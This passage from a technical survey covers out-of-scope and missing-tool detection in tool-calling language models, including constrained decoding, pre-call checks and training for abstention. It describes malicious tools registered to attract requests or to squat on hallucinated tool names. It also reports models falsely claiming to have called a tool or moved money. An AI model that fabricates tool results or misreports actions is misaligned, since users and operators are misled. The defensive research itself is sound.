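Each training example has an equal effect on the radius, so the loss is lowest when the radius equals the median distance, with half of the examples outside. A system with this radius would refuse about half of the requests it could handle. F1 scores for known intents reached 89%, which is too high for that, so the radii in the tests must have been wider.

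In the refund example, suppose five training requests for `transfer_funds` lie 0.5, 0.8, 1.0, 1.3 and 1.9 from the centre, and the learned radius is 1.5. "Crop this photo" might lie 6 from the centre, well outside the radius. "Refund my $40 charge" might lie at 0.9, because it mentions an amount and asks for money to move, so the system would accept it as a transfer. Only a radius below 0.9 would exclude it, and that would also exclude three of the five real transfers.

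BERT learned its features by separating the known intents from each other, and nothing in that training rewarded it for separating transfers from refunds. A different feature space could separate them.

Zhang and colleagues tested their method on requests from bank customers, sorted into 77 intents, some of which they removed from training. All the removed intents are about banking, so they are near unknowns. The table shows F1 for rejecting them:

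| Method | 25% of intents known | 50% known | 75% known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 41.4% | 41.2% | 39.2% |
| OpenMax | 51.3% | 54.3% | 50.9% |
| DOC | 61.4% | 55.1% | 50.6% |
| Learned spheres | 84.6% | 78.4% | 66.5% |

Spheres clearly performed best, although the softmax method used a fixed threshold of 0.5, not tuned for this data. The sphere scores fall from left to right partly because unknown requests make up a smaller share of the test, which lowers precision.

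*A Multi-cluster Boundary Learning Method for Out-of-Scope Intent Detection via MiniLM Embedding* (2026) uses CLINC150 and the same banking data to test a boundary method with several clusters. When users phrase an intent in very different ways, several small regions could fit it more closely than one sphere, but a refund request could still fall inside one of those regions.

### Distances inside larger models

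Larger language models produce better features. Liu, Zhan and colleagues (2023), in *How Good Are LLMs at Out-of-Distribution Detection?*, took the internal vector for the last token of each text from the first LLaMA models and measured its distance to known examples. Without extra training, cosine distance, which compares the directions of two vectors, accepted fewer than 1% of far unknowns while accepting 95% of known texts. Far unknowns were texts such as general questions when the known texts were film reviews.

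Near unknowns were much harder to reject. With half of CLINC150's banking intents as the known classes, the 7-billion-parameter model accepted 59% of requests for the other half, and the 65-billion-parameter model accepted 20%. Fine-tuning the smaller model on the known intents lowered its rate to 15%, and fine-tuning with just ten examples per intent lowered it to 16%.

The remaining errors look a lot like the refund case. When the known intent was checking a bank balance, RoBERTa, an improved version of BERT, tended to accept "what are my bills this month". LLaMA usually rejected such requests but accepted "what is the balance on my bills".

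### Prompting with a "none" option

A language model can also do the whole task from a prompt that lists the intents and tells it to answer "unknown" if none fits. Wang, He and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond the Known*, tried this with GPT-3.5. When they listed half of the 77 banking intents, the model answered "unknown" to only 22% of requests for the other half. UniNL, a fine-tuned classifier that uses nearest-neighbour distance, rejected 78% of them.

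GPT-3.5 got worse at rejecting unknown banking requests as the prompt listed more intents. It rejected 73% of them with 5 intents, 49% with 20 and 32% with 40, while UniNL's rejection rate fell only from 91% to 77%. Adding five example requests for each of the 40 intents raised GPT-3.5's accuracy on known requests from 67% to 87%, but raised its rejection rate for unknown requests by just one percentage point.

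Using a better model didn't solve this either. GPT-4 sorted 87.5% of known requests correctly and GPT-3.5 only 74.8%, yet their rejection rates were 49.5% and 48.5%. Better classification evidently doesn't bring better rejection in every kind of model, though Vaze and colleagues found that it does in image classifiers. GPT-3.5 also made up intents. When asked how many prime numbers there are between 0 and 100, it answered "math", which wasn't on the list.

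The breadth of the labels matters too. Arora and colleagues wrote 20 narrow shopping intents, such as finding a laptop within a budget, and merged them into broader ones, up to five at a time. As the intents grew broader or more numerous, the language models became worse at detecting out-of-scope requests, and their performance fell more steeply than that of a small fine-tuned classifier. Broader intents hardly affected the language models' accuracy on in-scope requests. In a tool registry, a model might therefore wrongly choose a tool called `manage_payments` for refund requests more often than one called `transfer_funds`.

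Arora and colleagues also compared prompting with distance on a single model, Mistral-7B. In their two-step method, the model first picks an intent without a "none" option. The system then compares the model's internal vector for the request with the vectors of that intent's training examples, and rejects the request if they are too different. On three sets of real customer requests, the results were:

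| Dataset | Out-of-scope recall, prompt only | Out-of-scope recall, two steps | In-scope accuracy, prompt only | In-scope accuracy, two steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SOFMattress | 46.5% | 71.5% | 84.2% | 76.7% |
| Curekart | 37.6% | 78.2% | 86.3% | 73.6% |
| Powerplay11 | 20.5% | 95.0% | 68.9% | 41.1% |

The distance check detected far more out-of-scope requests but also made many more errors on in-scope ones. If 50 of every 1,000 requests are out of scope, the Curekart figures imply about 20 fewer wrong acceptances and about 120 more errors on requests the assistant could have handled. A looser threshold would reduce both effects.

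### Newer models

The prompt format has changed little. *Intent Recognition and Out-of-Scope Detection using LLMs in Multi-party Conversations* (2025) also lists the intents and defines an out-of-scope label in its prompt, and adds the earlier messages in the conversation for context.

Results have improved. Rodrigues and Vas (2026), in *When Do LLMs Replace Fine-Tuned NLU?*, gave Claude Haiku 4.5 all 150 CLINC150 intents and an out-of-scope option, with no examples. It caught 85.6% of out-of-scope requests, compared with 58.1% for a RoBERTa classifier trained on the full dataset. In an earlier test by Wang and colleagues, GPT-3.5 was given half of the same intents and caught only 37% of unknown requests. Those requests came from the other half, so the two tests aren't equivalent, but a list of 150 labels no longer seems to be a serious obstacle.

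Rodrigues and Vas conclude that developers should favour the language model where out-of-scope handling is critical to safety, but the choice depends on how much harm each kind of error does. Their recall and F1 figures imply that Claude wrongly rejected about 3.5% of in-scope requests and RoBERTa about 0.2%. If 50 of every 1,000 requests were out of scope, Claude would wrongly accept 7 and needlessly refuse 33, while RoBERTa would accept 21 and refuse 2. RoBERTa makes fewer errors overall, but Claude is the better choice for an assistant that moves money. The study compares each system at only one setting, and a stricter setting for RoBERTa might close some of the gap in wrongly accepted requests.

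A second experiment is closer to tool selection. Rodrigues and Vas split the 150 intents evenly between two imaginary apps. A RoBERTa classifier trained on the first app scored 0% on the second because it had no outputs for the new intents. Rodrigues and Vas gave Claude only the list of intents for the app in use, and it scored about 94% on both. They didn't pair one app's requests with the other app's list, so the experiment doesn't show whether Claude can detect that a function is missing.

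### What carries over to tools

The performance gap between sorting known requests and rejecting unknown ones almost certainly carries over to requests written in ordinary language, because it also appears in When2Call and the other tool benchmarks. The difficulty of rejecting unknown requests that resemble known ones almost certainly carries over too, as the SABEval results suggest.

Intent tests may even understate the problem. An intent label has no parameters, so these tests don't measure how much more likely a model is to call a tool when the request matches the tool's parameters. A model that answers "unknown" when "transfer" is only a label might still call `transfer_funds` when the request supplies an amount and two accounts. Neither the intent studies nor SABEval compared labels and tools on the same requests.

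List length and label breadth may plausibly affect tool selection too, but this is less certain. To test it, researchers would have to leave out the refund tool while adding unrelated tools or replacing narrow tools with broad ones. The tool benchmarks described earlier don't do this, and the evidence from intents comes mostly from models now several generations old.

DOC and learned spheres are the hardest to transfer because, like the earlier distance scores, they need example requests for each new tool. A language model could write some from the tool's description, which would give the tool a sphere on its first day. However, that sphere may fit real requests poorly, because customers may phrase things quite differently from the invented examples.

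## Where in a tool-calling system can a request be rejected?

A system can reject a request before it looks for a tool, while it compares tools, while the model writes the call, or just before the call runs. The refund request can pass the first and last of these checks. It passes the first because it does need a tool, and it can pass the last because a call to `transfer_funds` can have a real tool name and valid inputs. The system has the best chance of rejecting it in between, at a step that compares what the customer wants with what each tool does and can return "none of these", but several common designs lack such a step.

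### One learned token per tool

ToolkenGPT, a method from 2023, gives each tool its own token in the model's vocabulary. Each time the model picks its next token, it chooses among these tool tokens and ordinary words. If it picks the token for `transfer_funds`, it stops writing text and fills in the tool's inputs. It makes no call as long as it keeps picking ordinary words.

Yakovlev, Nikolenko and Bout (2024), in *Toolken+*, observe that this design calls tools too often and can't use their documentation. They add a second decision:

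1. When a tool token wins, take the $k$ highest-scoring tools and put their documentation in the prompt.
2. Choose between those tools and a learned option called "Reject".
3. If "Reject" wins, drop the tools and let the original model write the next word.

The second step uses the formula

$$p_{\text{rank}} = \text{softmax}\left(W h + m(\mathcal{T}_k)\right)$$

where $h$ is the model's internal vector for the text so far and $W$ has one row for each tool and one for "Reject". The mask $m$ is 0 for the $k$ candidates and for "Reject", and $-\infty$ for everything else, so "Reject" is always available.

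Toolken+ trains "Reject" on the places where ToolkenGPT wrongly picked a tool when the training text continued with a word. In one maths problem, James slept "2/3 of what Harry slept", and ToolkenGPT called the division tool at the fraction. Toolken+ rejected the call and continued the text. With four arithmetic tools and $k = 1$, adding "Reject" raised accuracy on school maths problems by 0.7 to 1.9 percentage points across four models, though accuracy stayed below 20% for all of them.

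All of these mistakes are needless calls, and none involves a missing tool. Yakovlev and colleagues left "Reject" out of the tool-selection test because every request in it had a fitting tool, so we don't know whether the model would choose "Reject" for the refund request. Even if it did, the model would only go back to writing text, and that text could be a false claim that the refund had gone through.

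### A judge that never sees the tools

*Chain-of-Tools* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) separates the decision to call a tool from the choice of tool. Before each new token, a small network called the Tool Judge turns the model's internal vector into a score between 0 and 1. If the score is above a threshold, typically 0.5, a search picks the tool whose description best matches the request.

A judge that scores whether a request needs a tool could learn to distinguish "How does a refund differ from a chargeback?" from "Refund my $40", because only the second needs one. It can't learn whether the tool exists, because its input doesn't include the registry. Adding or removing `issue_refund` therefore doesn't change the score, although it changes the right response. The refund request correctly gets a high score even when `issue_refund` is missing, and the search then returns `transfer_funds`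 because it always takes the best match.

The search is also much weaker on new tools. Wu and colleagues report that, on a test with 1,836 tools, it chose correctly for 35.1% of questions when the tool had appeared in training and 10.4% when it hadn't. ToolkenGPT scored 23.8% on tools from training and 0% on new ones, because it has no token for a tool it wasn't trained on.

### Searching for the nearest tool

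A nearest-neighbour search returns a tool for every request, so a system can reject a request only if it sets a minimum similarity or adds a later check. *NTILC* describes neither. Its search compares vectors produced by an encoder to find the closest tool. The system then gives the model that tool's schema and restricts its output to valid arguments. If the search returns `transfer_funds`, the model cannot refuse until the transfer has run.

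Whether a similarity threshold could be used to reject requests depends on how the encoder learned its scores. Training in Chain-of-Tools only required the right tool to outscore the others in the same batch. As with softmax logits, only the differences between scores matter, so a score of 0.6 has no fixed meaning. Mattioli and colleagues similarly prefer the task description that ranks the right tool highest, regardless of how similar the description and the tool are.

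NTILC offers a better basis for a threshold. Its training aims for a similarity above 0.75 between a request and the right tool, and below 0.25 between a request and any other tool, so 0.5 would be a natural first guess. But every training request had a matching tool, because a language model wrote the requests by imagining what users of each registered tool might ask. If the registry lacked `issue_refund`, the encoder might never have seen a refund request, so it might not have learned to place one far from `transfer_funds`.

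NTILC also has a second training objective, which pushes apart tools that have similar descriptions but take different inputs. It gives each pair of tools a weight:

$$w_{ij} = 1 - \frac{|\text{Sig}(t_i) \cap \text{Sig}(t_j)|}{|\text{Sig}(t_i) \cup \text{Sig}(t_j)|}$$

Here $\text{Sig}(t)$ is the set of a tool's required argument names, argument types, return type and some other metadata. Training pushes two tools apart more strongly the more they differ in these. This raised accuracy on easily confused tools from 70.8% to 75.0% in tests where the right tool was always present.

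The weight is zero for two tools with identical signatures, such as one that checks Nintendo sales and one that checks PlayStation sales. So this objective doesn't help with pairs like these, whose matching parameters can lead models to call the wrong tool.

A later check could reject requests that a threshold wrongly accepts. For example, the system could show the model the definitions of the closest few tools and let it answer "none" before it writes any arguments. Toolken+ has such a step, and reranking three tools took 2.6 times as long as accepting ToolkenGPT's first choice. That may be too slow for a balance lookup, but the delay is acceptable before moving money.

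### New tools can look like missing ones

A low similarity can mean that no tool fits the request, or that the right tool is new and the encoder has put it in the wrong place. A threshold rejects the request in both cases. Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *LoSemB*, trained a search model on part of ToolBench, a large collection of tools and requests, and held out some of the tools. On the harder of two subsets, accuracy fell by 4.6% in relative terms when 10% of the tools were unseen, and by 21.7% when 30% were.

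In one example, a user planning a family gathering asks for colourful mocktail recipes. The right tool is The Cocktail DB, which was unseen, but the search returned a general recipe tool instead.

Suppose the payments company registers a new tool, `issue_refund`. The encoder might give the refund request a hypothetical similarity of 0.45 to `issue_refund` and 0.55 to `transfer_funds`. The system then calls `transfer_funds` if the threshold is 0.5, and refuses a request it could now fulfil if the threshold is 0.6. No threshold produces the right call, because the encoder ranks `transfer_funds` above `issue_refund`.

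Zhuang and colleagues use records of which tools served similar requests to place unseen tools more accurately. Their method starts from a request associated with the new tool, which a developer may not have when the tool is first added.

### Tools listed in the prompt

When the prompt lists the tools, the model itself can reject the request by writing text instead of a call. The prompt already contains the information needed for this decision, namely the request and the description of every visible tool.

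When the model replies with text instead of a tool call, the application can't tell a refusal from a follow-up question or a false confirmation without interpreting the words. A developer can make the refusal explicit by adding a function called something like `no_suitable_tool`, with one parameter for what the user needed. The application can then detect the refusal directly, and the developer gets a record of which missing tools users keep asking for.

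A function such as `no_suitable_tool` also lets the model abstain when a setting such as OpenAI's "required" option forces a call, but the model may not use it. The request "Refund $40 from the gym to my current account" supplies everything `transfer_funds` requires, while `no_suitable_tool` has no parameters for the amount or the accounts. If models favour tools whose parameters the request fills, they may wrongly choose `transfer_funds` here.

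A prompt can force a call without any special setting. In *Brief Is Better*, Qi (2026) proposes a template that ends with "Function:", so that the model names a function before anything else. This eliminated invented function names in a test where the right function was always on the list. For the refund request, the same template would push the model to name a tool when it should name none.

### Allowing only registered names

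Constrained decoding stops a model from writing an invented name in the first place. As *Mitigating Errors in LLM-Generated Web API Invocations* (2026) explains, a program checks at each step which tokens could continue a valid output and sets the probability of all the others to zero. If $p_j$ is the model's probability for token $j$, and $m_j$ is 1 for an allowed token and 0 for a forbidden one, the new probability is

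$$p'_j = \frac{m_j\, p_j}{\sum_i m_i\, p_i}$$

Constrained decoding guarantees that the output has the right form. In *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* (2026), one model without constraints called `todo.complete`, which wasn't on its list of tools. With constraints, every output followed the tool definitions, though some still had wrong argument values.

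If a model can choose only listed functions, its replacement for an invented name depends on whether the right tool is available. Qi gave small Qwen models 200 BFCL tasks, each with two to four functions, one of them correct. After 256 tokens of reasoning, the 1.5-billion-parameter model invented a function in 18% of tasks and picked a wrong listed one in 28%. When Qi forced it to choose the most probable listed name, both kinds of error disappeared. When the model did no reasoning, the same restriction cut wrong listed choices from 30.5% to 24.5%.

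Restricting a model to registered tool names can correct its choice when the right tool is on the list. When the right tool is missing, every registered name is wrong, and the model has to call one of them unless the list also includes a way to decline. Without that option, a model that would have made up the name `issue_refund`, and triggered a harmless error, has to call `transfer_funds` or `get_balance` instead.

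### How a shared prefix can trap the model

Even with "None" on the list, restricting the output token by token can lead to a tool to which the model had given a very low probability. *AdapTrack* (Li, 2025) gives an example from ordinary programming, in which a model would have written `matrix_rank` but the constraint forbade that name. The constraint raised the probability of `matrix_power` from 0.2% to 57.7%, making it the decoder's most likely choice.

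The same could happen with the refund request. Suppose that, without restrictions, the model would write these names with these probabilities (again invented):

| Name | Registered? | Without restriction | Masking one token at a time | Comparing whole names |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| `get_refund` | No | 88% | 0% | 0% |
| `None` | Allowed | 8% | 8% | 67% |
| `transfer_funds` | Yes | 3% | 3% | 25% |
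| `get_balance` | Yes | 1% | 89% | 8% |

If the model writes "get_" as one token, the program allows it because `get_balance` starts that way. The token has a probability of 89%, the sum for the two names that begin with it. The program then allows only "balance" to follow, so the model calls `get_balance`, which had a probability of 1%, even though declining was the second most likely option.

Comparing whole names avoids this because it removes `get_refund` and rescales the other three. Qi's method compares whole names, but it needs extra computation for each tool on the list.

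The restriction also discards evidence that a tool is missing. An attempt to write `get_refund` suggests that the model has identified the customer's request but has no tool for it. Once the program changes the name to `get_balance`, the log contains only an ordinary balance lookup.

### What happens when "None" is on the list

Lee (2026), in *Repair, Not Improvement*, measured how constrained decoding affects abstention when "None" remains available. The test used 200 requests from MetaTool, a public benchmark, each in two versions. In one, the ten listed tools included the right one, and in the other they didn't. Three Qwen3 models answered freely in up to 256 tokens, or chose one of the ten names or "None". In English, the results were:

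| Model | Correct refusals, free | Correct refusals, constrained | Correct tool, free | Correct tool, constrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 65.0% | 35.5% | 26.0% | 43.0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B | 77.0% | 50.5% | 33.8% | 45.0% |
| Qwen3-4B | 57.0% | 48.2% | 12.9% | 72.5% |

All three models became better at choosing tools and worse at declining requests. In Korean, the 1.7-billion-parameter model's refusal score fell by 24.5 points, while the other two models' scores barely changed.

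Part of this gain comes from answer length, because the constrained models also had to stop after one line. Lee tested a third version with the one-line limit but no restriction on tool names. For the 4-billion-parameter model in English, the limit alone accounted for 53.7 of the 59.6 points gained on tool choice. The scoring counted any answer that named two tools as wrong, and a long answer has more room to name two.

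The smallest model's results in Korean show how a simple before-and-after test can mislead. The one-line limit lowered its score on refusals by 20.0 points, and the restriction on names then raised it by 19.5. The recovered refusals didn't reflect better judgement. Across the experiment, the restriction turned 698 wrong responses into correct refusals, and 545 of those responses had previously contained no readable answer.

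If 50 of every 1,000 requests were out-of-registry, the restriction would lead to about 15 fewer correct refusals and about 160 more correct calls, based on the English figures for the smallest model. By count, the restriction is clearly worth having. But the count understates the harm for tools that move money, because the application stops when it can't read an answer but acts on a wrong tool name.

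*Don't Adapt Small Language Models for Tools* reports the same trade-off. Restricting names raised one Qwen2.5 model's tool-selection accuracy from 49.5% to 78.1% on a test with many format errors. On MetaTool requests with no suitable tool, the same restriction lowered a smaller Qwen2.5 model's accuracy from 83.6% to 60.9%, even though the model could still answer "None".

These are all small models, and Lee's prompts for the unanswerable requests included two examples answered "None", which probably raised the refusal rates. The drop is still a good reason to test refusals separately after turning on constrained decoding. A careless constraint can also block tool calls. Lee describes a study in which a required output format stopped open models from calling any tools because it forbade the bracket that opens a call.

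### Checks just before the call runs

The last chance to stop a wrong call comes when the application receives it. Ordinary software can check that the tool exists and that the arguments are valid. Garimella, Khandelwal and colleagues (2026), in *RGFC*, turned such checks into a three-stage test, which stops at the first failure:

1. Registry conformance: is the tool's name on the list that the model saw?
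2. Structural completeness: does the call include every required argument and no extra ones?
3. Argument grounding: does the user's request contain the values in the call?

A call to an invented `issue_refund` tool fails the first stage. But if a customer writes "Refund $40 from the gym to my current account", the model may instead call `transfer_funds` with 40, "gym" and "current account". This call is wrong because the customer asked for a refund, but it passes every stage because the tool's name is on the list, the three required arguments are present, and all three values appear in the request.

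Garimella and colleagues state that the first stage checks only whether a tool is available, not whether it's the right one. This kind of check can't detect a substitution because it compares the call with the tool's schema and the customer's words, not with what the customer wanted done.

"Refund my $40 charge" would often fail because it names neither account. The model would have to omit the accounts, which fails the second stage, or invent them, which fails the third. This rejection is lucky, and if the application returns an error such as "source account missing", that could lead the model to complete the wrong call, perhaps by asking the customer for an account number.

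The transfer service has its own checks and should refuse to take money from a gym's account on a customer's instructions. But it would have no reason to refuse a transfer between the customer's own accounts, which a model might try next.

In the RGFC experiments, six small models got up to 15 attempts at each call, with no feedback except that the last attempt had failed. On tasks taken from BFCL, the share of calls with a registered name rose from 66% to 99%, but F1 against the correct calls rose only from 0.61 to 0.63. Many calls were evidently still wrong after their names were repaired, partly because of wrong arguments.

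If an application answers a call to `issue_refund` with "unknown tool, try again", the model may call `transfer_funds` next. Treating an unknown name as a sign that the tool may be missing would be safer. Garimella and colleagues measure how close an unknown name is to the nearest registered one, which helps distinguish misspelled names from invented ones. An application shouldn't use this measure to correct names automatically, since `transfer_refund` is only a few letters away from `transfer_funds`.

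A retry loop also needs to accept a refusal as a final answer. The first RGFC stage counts a missing tool name as a failure, so a loop that used the same rule would make the model try again even when it had correctly declined to call a tool.

Calls fail much more often when the registry is large. On the BFCL tasks, 63% of single attempts passed all three stages with small registries and 9% with large ones, where more of the failures came at the first stage. The added tools were random, so these figures are weak evidence about registries full of near-duplicates.

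### Who can add a tool to the registry?

In the cases so far, the wrong tool resembles the right one by accident. But some registries accept tools from outside the company, such as those on other firms' servers, and anyone who can add a tool can try to attract requests by writing a description that matches them.

A selector that always picks the nearest match is especially vulnerable to malicious tools when the registry lacks the tool a request needs. A malicious refund tool has to outrank a genuine `issue_refund` if the registry has one, but otherwise it only has to match the request more closely than `transfer_funds` does. A description that begins "Refunds a charge to the customer's card" easily does that. The call then sends the customer's details to whoever runs the malicious tool, even if the tool returns an error.

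A similarity threshold doesn't help against an attacker's tool description, because the description would score higher than most honest ones. Blankenstein and colleagues' experiments with edited descriptions suggest that the basic method of attack would work, but they don't show how often an attacker would succeed.

An attacker can also exploit tool names that models invent. If models often call `issue_refund` when no such tool exists, the attacker can register a tool under that name, and calls that used to fail will now run. The risk is higher when the invented names are easy to guess, as `issue_refund` is.

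Language models also sometimes invent names for software packages, the ready-made code that a program downloads by name. *PackMonitor* (2026) prevents this by checking each name against a finite registry of packages while the model writes, but it can't detect a malicious package that someone has already registered under a plausible name. Constrained decoding and the first stage of RGFC have the same limitation.

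These checks should therefore use a list of only the tools the developer has approved, not everything in a public catalogue. *NTILC* recommends such allow-lists, along with a risk label for each tool and a policy filter that runs before any call. An outside refund tool would then need approval before it could receive a customer's request. These measures don't remove the original problem, because `transfer_funds` would also be on the approved list.

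## Does training make models better or worse at declining?

Training can make models better or worse at declining, depending largely on whether declining is ever the right answer in the training data. Models that practise only on requests their tools can fulfil tend to get better at calling tools and worse at noticing that one is missing. *The Reasoning Trap* (Yin, Sha and colleagues, 2026) describes an extreme case in which training raised a model's failure rate from 35% to 90% on requests it had no tools for. Training on examples where the right tool is missing can undo much of this harm, but some versions of this training also make models worse at ordinary tool calls.

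### Practice on requests that always have a tool

Most training data for tool calling pairs each request with a list that includes the right tool. A model trained only on such data learns which tool to pick but not that it can decline to pick one.

Lin, Wen and colleagues (2024) found in *Hammer* that as they fine-tuned small models on a public set of 60,000 correct function calls, the models got better at calling functions but worse at detecting when none of the listed functions suited the request.

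When Xu and colleagues increased the number of ordinary training examples from 1,000 to 5,000, their model completed more tasks, but its rate of hallucinated calls stayed level or rose slightly. They suspect that the examples included too few tasks that can't be completed. They also tried two existing reinforcement learning methods, which reward a model for finishing tasks or for taking good steps towards finishing them. Llama 3.1 8B's hallucination rate was 50.8% before this training, 50.5% after one method and 52.9% after the other.

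Larger models hallucinated less in Xu and colleagues' tests of models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters. SABEval and When2Call found no such benefit from size. Xu and colleagues also count malformed calls and invented inputs as hallucinations, and larger models may simply make fewer of those mistakes.

### Training a model to reason before it calls

Yin and colleagues measure failures with a small benchmark called SimpleToolHalluBench, which has two requests for each of 296 tools. In the first test, the model has no tools and the user asks it to use one by name. In the second, the model has one irrelevant tool and the user describes a task that needs a different one. A response fails if it claims to have the missing tool, calls any tool, or answers the request directly. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, grades the responses.

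Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct often failed even before the extra training. When a user told it to look up a restaurant with `get_restaurant_address`, it claimed to have used the tool and gave the address as "123 Delicious St, Foodville, USA".

The researchers then trained this model on SynTool, a set of artificial tasks that require tool calls, using group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). The model attempts each task several times, and attempt $i$ earns a reward $r_i$ that depends on the outcome. In the simplest version of the method, training makes an attempt more or less likely according to its advantage over the group's average reward $\bar r$:

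$$A_i = r_i - \bar r$$

Suppose a model makes four attempts at our refund request while `issue_refund` is available. It issues the refund in two attempts, and each gets a reward of 1. It calls `transfer_funds` in another and declines in the last, and both get 0. The average reward is 0.5, so each success has an advantage of 0.5, while the wrong call and the refusal each have an advantage of −0.5. Every SynTool task comes with the tools that solve it, so a refusal never gets a higher reward than a wrong call.

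One version of the model had to write out its reasoning before acting, while another called tools directly. The data, reward and settings were the same for both:

| Model | Failures with no tools | Failures with one irrelevant tool | Reward on SynTool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 34.8% | 54.7% | 0.22 |
| Trained to call directly | 41.4% | 63.6% | 0.28 |
| Trained to reason, then call | 90.2% | 100.0% | 0.45 |

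Yin and colleagues conclude that the reasoning step accounts for most of the harm, because reinforcement learning without it did far less damage. But the model that reasoned also learned the task much better, with its reward rising by 0.23 compared with 0.06 for the other model. Perhaps failures increase the more thoroughly a model learns from tasks that never reward declining, and reasoning only made that learning more effective. The study doesn't compare the two models at equal reward, which would help separate these explanations.

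Ordinary tests would not have revealed the problem. The reasoning model's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following, fell only from 62.4% to 59.8%, and its score on BFCL's multi-turn tool tasks rose from 13.6% to 23.5%. But when a user asked it to move $500 between two accounts and it had no tools, its output included a line of code for the transfer and a statement that this call would move the money.

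### Reasoning learned from maths or from another model

Training without tools can also make a model worse at declining. Yin and colleagues trained the same Qwen model with GRPO on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. The model got better at maths, but its failure rates rose on both parts of the benchmark.

They suggest that rewarding confident step-by-step reasoning teaches a model to fill gaps with plausible content. However, every GSM8K problem has an answer, so here too training never rewarded the model for admitting that it couldn't do something. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers could add unsolvable problems and reward the model for recognising them.

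The study also compares existing models with versions that reason more. Some of these versions are distilled, which means that they learned from the outputs of a stronger reasoning model. The first figure in each pair is for the version with less reasoning:

| Model | Source of the reasoning | Failures with no tools | Failures with one irrelevant tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 34.8% → 74.3% | 54.7% → 78.7% |
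| Llama 3.1 8B | Distilled from DeepSeek-R1 | 62.5% → 96.3% | 99.7% → 100% |
| DeepSeek 671B | Further training (V3 → R1) | 10.8% → 17.6% | 33.8% → 42.6% |
| Qwen3-4B | Separate "Thinking" model | 3.4% → 29.4% | 24.0% → 32.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | Separate "Thinking" model | 3.7% → 6.1% | 23.3% → 30.7% |
| Kimi K2 | Separate "Thinking" model | 1.0% → 4.4% | 15.5% → 21.3% |
| Qwen3-8B | Reasoning switched on | 4.1% → 5.4% | 36.2% → 56.8% |
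| Qwen3-32B | Reasoning switched on | 5.1% → 8.8% | 46.6% → 50.7% |

Failures rose in all 16 comparisons, which is hard to attribute to chance. But only the last two rows compare a model with itself; the other pairs also differ in their training. Only one of the four increases in those two rows is large. The rise from 4.1% to 5.4% is a difference of four requests out of 296.

### Changes inside the model

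To look for a cause inside the model, Yin and colleagues compared its internal vectors before and after the maths training. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA), which measures how similarly two models arrange the same set of inputs:

$$\text{CKA}(K, L) = \frac{\text{HSIC}(K, L)}{\sqrt{\text{HSIC}(K, K)\,\text{HSIC}(L, L)}}$$

Here $K$ contains the similarity between each pair of inputs inside the first model, $L$ contains the same for the second, and HSIC measures how closely the two sets of similarities match. A CKA of 1 means the arrangements match. For maths problems, CKA stayed above 0.9 in every layer. For tool requests, it fell below 0.75 in the early and middle layers, so the maths training may have disturbed the model's handling of tools.

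The model trained with SynTool makes this explanation less convincing. Its CKA fell to about 0.86–0.88 for both maths problems and tool requests. It failed every request in the irrelevant-tool test, even though its vectors for tool requests had changed less than those of the maths-trained model. The size of the change is therefore a poor predictor of how often a model will fail, and Yin and colleagues say they don't have a full causal account.

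### Removing the right tool from training examples

The most direct remedy is to train on requests that the available tools can't fulfil. In *APIGen*, Liu, Hoang and colleagues (2024) created 8,000 such examples from a dataset of correct calls and used them to help train the xLAM models. They removed either the tools that the correct answer would have called or a parameter that the call needed. For example, a request for the weather on 25 December might come with a weather tool that accepts only a city. The model was trained to respond to these requests with either an empty call or a short explanation.

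On BFCL, xLAM-7B correctly declined 80% of irrelevant tools, while the DeepSeek model it was based on declined 57%. Liu and colleagues didn't train a version without the 8,000 examples, so we don't know how much of that gain came from them. A high score for declining also doesn't show that a model uses tools well. In the same results, one configuration of Mistral Small declined 99.6% of irrelevant tools but got only 2% of simple calls right.

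Lin and colleagues took 7,500 examples from the 60,000 correct calls, removed the correct function from each example's list of functions and replaced the answer with an empty list. To decide how many to use, they fine-tuned a 1.5-billion-parameter model on 10,000 examples, varying the share in which the right function was missing. A larger share improved detection of missing functions but reduced accuracy on ordinary calls. The overall BFCL score was best at a share of about 10%.

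Lin and colleagues warn that this figure may not suit other models or datasets. The figure also depends on how BFCL weights the two skills. The developer of an assistant that moves money might reasonably accept more failed calls in return for fewer wrong ones.

The resulting model, Hammer-7B, declined 72.9% of BFCL's irrelevant tools, while xLAM-7B declined 79.8% on the same version of the benchmark. But in a category where a relevant function is available, Hammer scored 92.7% and xLAM scored 80.5%, so xLAM's better irrelevance score may partly reflect a general reluctance to call tools. The evidence is thin, because that category appears to have only 41 items (all its scores are multiples of 1/41).

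### Hiding the names of tools

Hammer's other technique, function masking, replaces the names of functions and parameters with random strings during training. For example, `transfer_funds` might become `k7_qxz` in both the tool list and the correct answer. The model can then succeed only by using the descriptions, because names memorised from earlier training are never correct.

When Lin and colleagues masked the names in a test, a small xLAM model lost much of its accuracy, while Hammer lost far less. Masking more of the training examples slowed learning on the training task but improved the model's score on a different benchmark.

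Masking might also help a model notice that a tool is missing, since the model has to compare the request with what each tool does. Lin and colleagues didn't test this separately. Even with masking, a model could still see that a request supplies everything a wrong tool needs, because the descriptions show what each parameter is for.

The APIGen and Hammer examples may even encourage models to rely on parameters. When researchers remove the right tool from a list, the remaining tools probably take different inputs, and some APIGen examples lack a parameter by design. A model could do well on such data by declining whenever a detail in the request has no matching parameter. That rule would fail for "Refund $40 from the gym to my current account", which fills every parameter of `transfer_funds`.

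Fine-tuning on cases where the wrong tool has all the right parameters can help models decline, as it did in SABEval, though this is only a guess about what the models learned.

### Preferring a refusal to a wrong call

A model that returns an empty call avoids taking a wrong action but doesn't tell the user why nothing happened. The xLAM models had learned to withhold calls, but on the When2Call benchmark they very rarely chose the answer that said they couldn't help. Ross and colleagues therefore made training data in which the target response is a written refusal, a follow-up question or a call, with 2,000 examples of each.

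They compared ordinary fine-tuning, which shows the model only correct responses, with preference training, which also shows it a wrong response to avoid. Their method is a relative of direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Xu and colleagues and Yin and colleagues use. For a request $x$ with a preferred response $y^+$ and a rejected response $y^-$, DPO minimises

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi(y^- \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^+ \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y^- \mid x)}\right]\right)$$

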